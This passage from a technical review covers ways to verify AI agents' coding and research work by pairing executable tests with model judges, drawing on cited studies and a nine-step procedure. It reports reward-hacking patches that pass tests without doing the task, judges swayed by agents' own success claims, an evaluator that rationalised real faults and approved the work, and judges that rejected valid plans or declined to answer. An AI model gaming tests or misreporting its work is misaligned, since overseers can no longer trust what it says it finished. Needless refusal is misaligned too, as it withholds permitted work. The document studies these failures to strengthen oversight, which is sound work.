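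More access can also help, but only if the judge uses it well. Sheshanarayana and Goli let judges request the hidden steps if they found the visible evidence insufficient. With this option, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.5–13.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 4.4–18.3% when it answered directly, and it improved in all 12 combinations of benchmark and type of omission. Averaged over all seven models, though, judges that could request evidence did worse than judges that answered directly. Some weaker models may have been unable to identify which steps to request. Judges could request only the stored record of the run, so the experiment doesn't show what a capable judge would gain from using the finished product.

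Better prompts help with some problems. Ugare and Chandra's template for tracing code made a judge more accurate, and a one-line instruction removed most of Sonnet's deference. But requiring a judge to cite its evidence barely reduced deference, and it hurt performance when part of the record was hidden. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95% of its correct verdicts when it had to list its evidence first, probably because it usually declined to answer.

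Adding more judges does not reliably help either. In the panel that sorted the overturned verdicts, Opus 4.7 alone agreed with the human labels on 77% of cases, while the three-model majority agreed on 74%, because the two weaker models sometimes outvoted Opus 4.7.

Another approach is to ask the judge narrower questions. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's planned steps in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and states what must be true before and after each step. After a run, Lean or a Python program checks the conditions that can be computed, and a model judges those expressed only in ordinary language. Plans that passed the formal check outperformed plans that failed it by an average of 11.94%. That figure reflects the quality of the plans, so it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts became more accurate.

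An experiment on finished work from teams of agents could test all of these replies. The sample should contain about as many failures as successes, and people who know each product would use it to determine whether the work succeeded. Each judge would see the lead's summary, the full record of every agent, or the running product, with and without a false claim of success. Repeating each judgment unchanged would show how many verdicts vary by chance. Comparing older and newer models from the same company would show how much model improvements help.

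The researchers would need to report false accepts and false rejects separately. Measuring a false-accept rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 wrong results. For comparison, someone should also write a coded check for each task before seeing any results. Some goals should include requirements that no program can check, which Wei and colleagues had to leave out. Human judgment would be the only standard for those requirements, so at least two people should judge each result independently.

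## Using executable checks and model judges together

The shop's download has to contain the right amounts, and its column headings have to make sense to an accountant. A program can check the amounts by comparing the file with the orders table. It can't check whether the headings make sense, but a model that reads the file can give a reasonable opinion on them. People who favour combining the two methods would therefore use programs to check whatever a program can compute and use a model only for the rest.

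Running a model judge after the executable checks have passed works better than either method alone if the judge finds faults that the checks miss. If both miss the same faults, the team pays for a judgment that only repeats the result of the checks.

### Checks first, judge second

Afoud and Wu use this order in VReAct. At each level of checking, ordinary program logic runs first and uses no tokens. Only work that passes goes to a model judge, which answers a single question that no program can answer. A controlling program enforces both verdicts, so the working agent can't overrule either.

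They illustrate the design with a bug report about timestamps that lose their time zone. The fix needs two edits, one to the code that writes timestamps and one to the code that reads them. After each edit, a program confirms that the patch applies, the file parses and the edit's own tests pass. The rest of the test suite then runs on the combined edits, and three tests that read the old format fail. Each edit was correct by itself, so the controller returns to the stage that divided the work. At the last level, a program reruns the test from the bug report, and the judge assesses whether the patch fixes the issue or only satisfies that test. That assessment might have caught the Qwen patch for Django, which passed its test without repairing the `flush` call.

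Their pilot study tested the design on a different kind of task, in which an agent with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions that require linking four facts from a set of paragraphs.

| Set-up | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 |
| Program checks | 10 | 8 |
| Program checks and a planner | 10 | 1 |
| Program checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

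The program checks rejected work 24 times, and 8 of those rejections led to a different answer that then passed. The judges rejected work three times, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. This supports running the program checks, which take less compute, before the judges. But the study had only five questions, and the second run with program checks alone gave exactly the same results as the first. The set-ups with checks also refused to repeat an identical tool call. That rule may explain much of the improvement, because the agents without checks kept calling the same tool until a limit stopped them.

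The pilot provides little evidence about what a judge adds. The judges used the same small model as the worker, and no run produced a confident wrong answer. One judge rejected all five plans it saw because they did not guarantee what a search would return, although no plan can guarantee that. The only correction came when the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, and three lines of code could have caught that. Afoud and Wu therefore suggest running a judge while building a harness and turning each recurring objection into a program check. In informal runs with larger models, the agents gave fluent wrong answers, and the judge rejected some that had passed every program check.

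Meta has used the same order on a large scale. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs the company's code after a test fails. As it works, the agent gets feedback from the tests and from static analysis, which examines code without running it. On a benchmark of 123 real failures, this feedback raised the share solved from 28.5% to 42.3%. A model judge then removes patches that pass the tests in an unacceptable way, and an engineer reviews the rest.

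The researchers tuned the judge on patches that engineers had labeled. The engineers' labels agreed with 86.7% of the judge's "poor" ratings, so roughly one rejection in eight was wrong. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the agent's fixes and merged 31.5% of those they reviewed. Some of the others may have been correct but unwanted, but the engineers evidently considered more than the tests and the judge covered.

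### Scoring several candidate patches

A harness can also run several attempts at a task and use both methods to choose one. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 was correct on 64.4%. Choosing an attempt by tests alone solved 43.7%, choosing by a model judge alone solved 42.8%, and choosing by both solved 51.0%.

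A second agent explored the project and wrote new tests. The harness kept the patches that passed the most existing tests and ranked them by how many new tests they passed. The ranking often failed to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many of the new tests passed before the bug was fixed, and many others failed even on the correct fix.

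Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if it passes an incorrect patch and fails a correct one. The shop test that wrongly expects cancelled orders to be missing would be an example. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the new tests on a small share of tasks.

The judge, which read the whole record of each attempt and returned a score between 0 and 1, had a different weakness. When the researchers trained a judge on the final patches alone, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the original judge relied heavily on the rest of the record. For one incorrect attempt, it gave most of its attention to the agent's own statements that its fix worked.

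The combined score is

score = number of new tests passed + judge's score

and the harness considers only the patches that the judge ranks highest. Suppose three patches for the shop pass 9, 9 and 8 tests, and the judge gives them 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their totals are 9.40, 9.80 and 8.95, so the second patch wins. The judge's score is never large enough to outweigh a whole test, so it mainly breaks ties. Excluding the patches that the judge ranked low raised the share solved from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it limited the harm from toxic tests.

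Running the project's existing tests raised the result from 42.9% with the judge alone to 47.4%, and the new tests added another 3.6 points. The combination still chose a wrong patch on about 21% of the tasks where a correct one was available.

Later work has kept this arrangement. Raghavendra and colleagues found that combining rubric scores with generated tests worked better than using either alone. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-stage version with a newer open model, DeepSWE-Preview, and 16 attempts per task. A judge discards half the attempts, existing tests and then new tests narrow down the rest, and the judge's scores decide among those that remain. This solved 59.3% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper's own variant, which replaces the first stage with a filter that takes less compute, solved 60.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

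All these results concern choosing the best of many attempts, so, as with SWE-RM, they don't provide the threshold that a stopping check needs.

### A judge that uses the running product

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes three agents that build web applications at Anthropic. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests the result. The evaluator uses a browser to click through the running application as a user would, and also examines the server and the database. It grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the generator gets the work back with an explanation.

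Before the generator writes the code for a stage, it agrees with the evaluator on what counts as finished. In one project, a program for making video games, the agreement for the level editor had 27 criteria.

A single agent working from the same request produced an application that looked right at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the player because the code connecting them to the game was broken. The three agents' version cost more than 20 times as much and was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The planner had asked for many more features than the single agent attempted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution.

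The evaluator was a poor tester at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised its instructions over several rounds. The improved evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluator to the end of the build. When the agents built a music production program, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A test that only checked the button's state would have passed. But the newer model could do more tasks reliably by itself, and the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those tasks. These are a developer's observations from a few projects, with no count of false accepts.

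The same arrangement works for documents. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had one agent write a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. A grader with the same model and tools, but no access to the writer's reasoning, checked the brief against a list of criteria. It opened every cited page, searched for the quoted words and decided whether the quotation supported the claim. A short program could do the search, but the last step needs judgment.

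The grader rejected the first draft because it lacked a figure for one cost and cited a news article for a company's losses. It rejected the second because the draft cited a press release filed with the US securities regulator instead of the annual or quarterly report the criteria required. The third draft passed. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default. If the criteria only require the brief to cover a topic, the grader can approve it after skimming the page, so the criteria should specify what evidence the grader must find.

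According to Anthropic's product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this feature improved task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop in the company's own tests. The announcement does not describe how the company ran those tests.

### What the second opinion is worth

The formula from the first section shows when a judge is worth adding. In an illustrative case, 600 of 1,000 results are correct. The tests accept 95% of the correct results and 20% of the wrong ones, while the judge accepts 90% of the correct results and 25% of the wrong ones.

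| Rule for accepting a result | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 570 | 80 | 88% |
| Judge agrees | 540 | 100 | 84% |
| Both, with independent errors | 513 | 20 | 96% |
| Both, but the judge passes half of the wrong results that the tests pass | 513 | 40 | 93% |
| Both, but the judge passes all the wrong results that the tests pass | 513 | 80 | 87% |
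| Either one, with independent errors | 597 | 160 | 79% |

In the second-to-last row, the judge removes none of the wrong results and rejects some correct ones, which leaves the owner slightly worse off than with tests alone.

It is therefore important to measure how often the judge accepts wrong results that have already passed the tests, which the studies of judges described earlier do not report. Judges trained to predict test results, such as SWE-RM, are likely to miss the same errors as the tests. A judge that opens the shop's spreadsheet and compares it with the owner's request uses different evidence, so its errors should overlap less with those of the tests. Running judges on PatchDiff's confirmed wrong patches, which had all passed SWE-bench's tests, could provide a first measurement.

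Requiring the tests and the judge to agree also takes more attempts. With these rates, each attempt has a 65% chance of passing the tests and a 53% chance of passing both. If attempts are independent, the agent needs about 1.5 attempts on average to pass the tests and 1.9 to pass both.

Running a model judge repeatedly makes a false accept more likely. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting unfinished work each time, and the harness runs it after each of 20 unfinished turns. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one false accept is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The real figure is probably lower because the judge evaluates nearly the same transcript each time, and it would be 2% if every verdict were the same. The harness can reduce the risk by running the judge only when the tests pass. If they pass on 4 of the 20 unfinished turns, the chance falls to about 8%,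 again assuming independence.

### When they disagree

If a check fails but the judge is satisfied, the check's verdict should stand for that run. Ending the task when either one passes it gives the worst results in the table. The check may still be wrong, so the disagreement is a reason to test the check on an example known to be correct. Wei and colleagues found many of their verifier's faults by examining such disagreements in practice runs.

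Judges can also help interpret failures. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that a model writes for a proposed code change. When such a test fails, several models use its code and output to estimate whether it has exposed a real bug or an intended change. They pass their scores and reasons to human reviewers, whose workload fell by about 70%. These judges help people decide which failures to examine but don't declare any code finished.

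The opposite disagreement, in which the checks pass but the judge rejects the work, is harder to settle. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three benchmarks and found that they often rejected correct code. Asking them to explain the verdict and propose a repair reduced false accepts but sharply increased false rejects. Its remedy is to run both the original code and the proposed repair on additional tests. If the judge reports that the shop's file lists refunds as positive amounts, the harness can download the file for a customer with a refund and check the sign.

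*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) shows why a judge's claims about code need to be confirmed by running it. The researchers wanted new tests to block exploits, which are patches that pass the existing tests without doing the task. A judge claimed 92 times that a new test would block an exploit, and running the tests settled 61 of those claims. The judge was right in 31 cases, but in 14 the test also rejected the correct patch, and in 16 it accepted the exploit. Overall, 65 of 105 model-written tests failed on a patch known to be correct. A test that a judge writes to support its objection therefore has to meet the same criteria as any other agent-written check.

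Some objections can't be tested, such as a complaint that the column headings would confuse an accountant. The harness can send the work back with the judge's reason, but if the objection persists, the owner should decide.

### When a check could not run

The other 31 of those 92 claims remained unsettled because their tests or exploits did not run properly. Sixteen tests could not be inserted into the project, seven crashed on the correct patch, and eight exploits could not be applied. Without these cases, the judge was right 51% of the time. Counting them as successes would have raised that figure to 67%, and counting them as failures would have lowered it to 34%. A harness likewise needs a separate verdict for such cases, like the INCAPACITY verdict described earlier.

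When a model runs the checks, it is easy to overlook one that could not run. Nowicki and Bhat warn that if the criteria prescribe a particular command and the command isn't available, the check never runs and nobody gets a warning. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* lists five possible results of an evaluation: satisfied, needs revision, out of iterations, failed and interrupted. "Failed" means that the criteria do not fit the work. None of the five means that a required check could not run, so the criteria should include an instruction not to approve the work in that case.

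When an executable check cannot run, for example because the test database is offline, the harness should repair the environment and try again, or deliver the work as unconfirmed and name the check that did not run. A model judge could still give an opinion, but if the harness accepted that opinion in place of the check, the owner would receive work marked "done" without knowing that nobody had run it.

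### Time and tokens

Model judges often use most of their tokens reading long records. In the four-stage system with DeepSWE-Preview, generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per task, and verifying them took about 1,035,000. The judge used 827,000 of those, mostly to read every attempt in full. Han and colleagues reduced the judge's reading by scoring attempts from the internal states that the model had already computed while writing them. The judge then read only the attempts that remained after the tests, which cut verification to 392,000 tokens without solving fewer tasks.

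A team that uses a closed model through a paid service can't see those internal states, but it can still run its tests first and have the judge read only what passes. Token counts don't include the cost of running the tests, which can be high if each run needs its own environment.

Writing more tests can be a better use of money than making more attempts. Jain and colleagues' system solved 47.6% of tasks with 16 attempts. Five more attempts raised that to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing instead raised it to 49.3%.

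Judging is cheap once someone has written the criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues spent $0.29 per task, about $0.25 of it on writing the rubric, and grading each patch cost only $0.003. Judges that use the product cost more. The music program took about four hours and $124 to build and check, and the one-page brief took 13 minutes, including three passes by the grader. For a small feature like the shop's download, a few tests and one review by a judge would probably be enough.

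### A procedure for a merged task

The following steps put the pieces in order for a job like the shop's. Each ends with the basis for it.

1. Before dividing the work, the lead agent lists what the request requires and asks the owner about anything it leaves open, such as cancelled orders. It marks each requirement as one that a program, a judge or the owner will decide. This rests mainly on reasoning. Rajasekaran's agents made similar agreements, but nobody has measured their effect separately.

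2. An agent writes the new checks, tries them on a correct example and on deliberately broken ones, and the harness locks them. VerifierBench provides evidence that untested checks often reject correct work. The advice to test them in this way is still reasoning.

3. The harness merges the parts in a clean checkout, builds the product, and runs the whole existing suite and the new integration tests. This step has the strongest evidence. Parallel agents often produced parts that passed alone and failed together, and running existing suites exposed faults in patches that had passed narrower tests.

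4. A script uses the product from start to finish, by logging in, clicking the button and comparing the file with the orders table. Individual cases support this, such as the plugin that passed against a stand-in and then hung. Nobody has measured how much an end-to-end run adds to good tests.

5. If a check fails, the agent gets the output and tries again, and the harness returns to step 3 after every change. If a check could not run, the harness fixes the environment or stops and reports the work as unconfirmed. This rests on reasoning and on the false reports that came from checking an old version.

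6. Once every check has passed, a judge that did not do the work uses the product and answers one question at a time about the requirements that no program can decide. It gets the owner's request but not the agents' summaries or any earlier verdict, and it has to show what it found. The experiments on missing evidence and on deference support limiting what it sees in this way. The benefit of asking one question at a time is a design argument.

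7. The harness tests the judge's objections by running the product wherever it can. A confirmed fault goes back to the agent and becomes a new check. If a run shows that the judge was wrong, the objection lapses, and the owner settles disputes about taste. There is evidence that many unconfirmed objections are mistaken, but no study has tested this way of handling them.

8. After a fixed number of rejections, the harness stops and reports which requirement is still unmet. A limit guarantees that the run ends, and the arithmetic on repeated looks is a reason to keep it low. The right number depends on the job.

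9. The owner downloads one real file and sends it to her accountant before customers see the button. Meta's engineers declined most of the fixes they reviewed at this stage, which is evidence that a final human check still matters. For a small change that is easy to undo, she could reasonably skip it.
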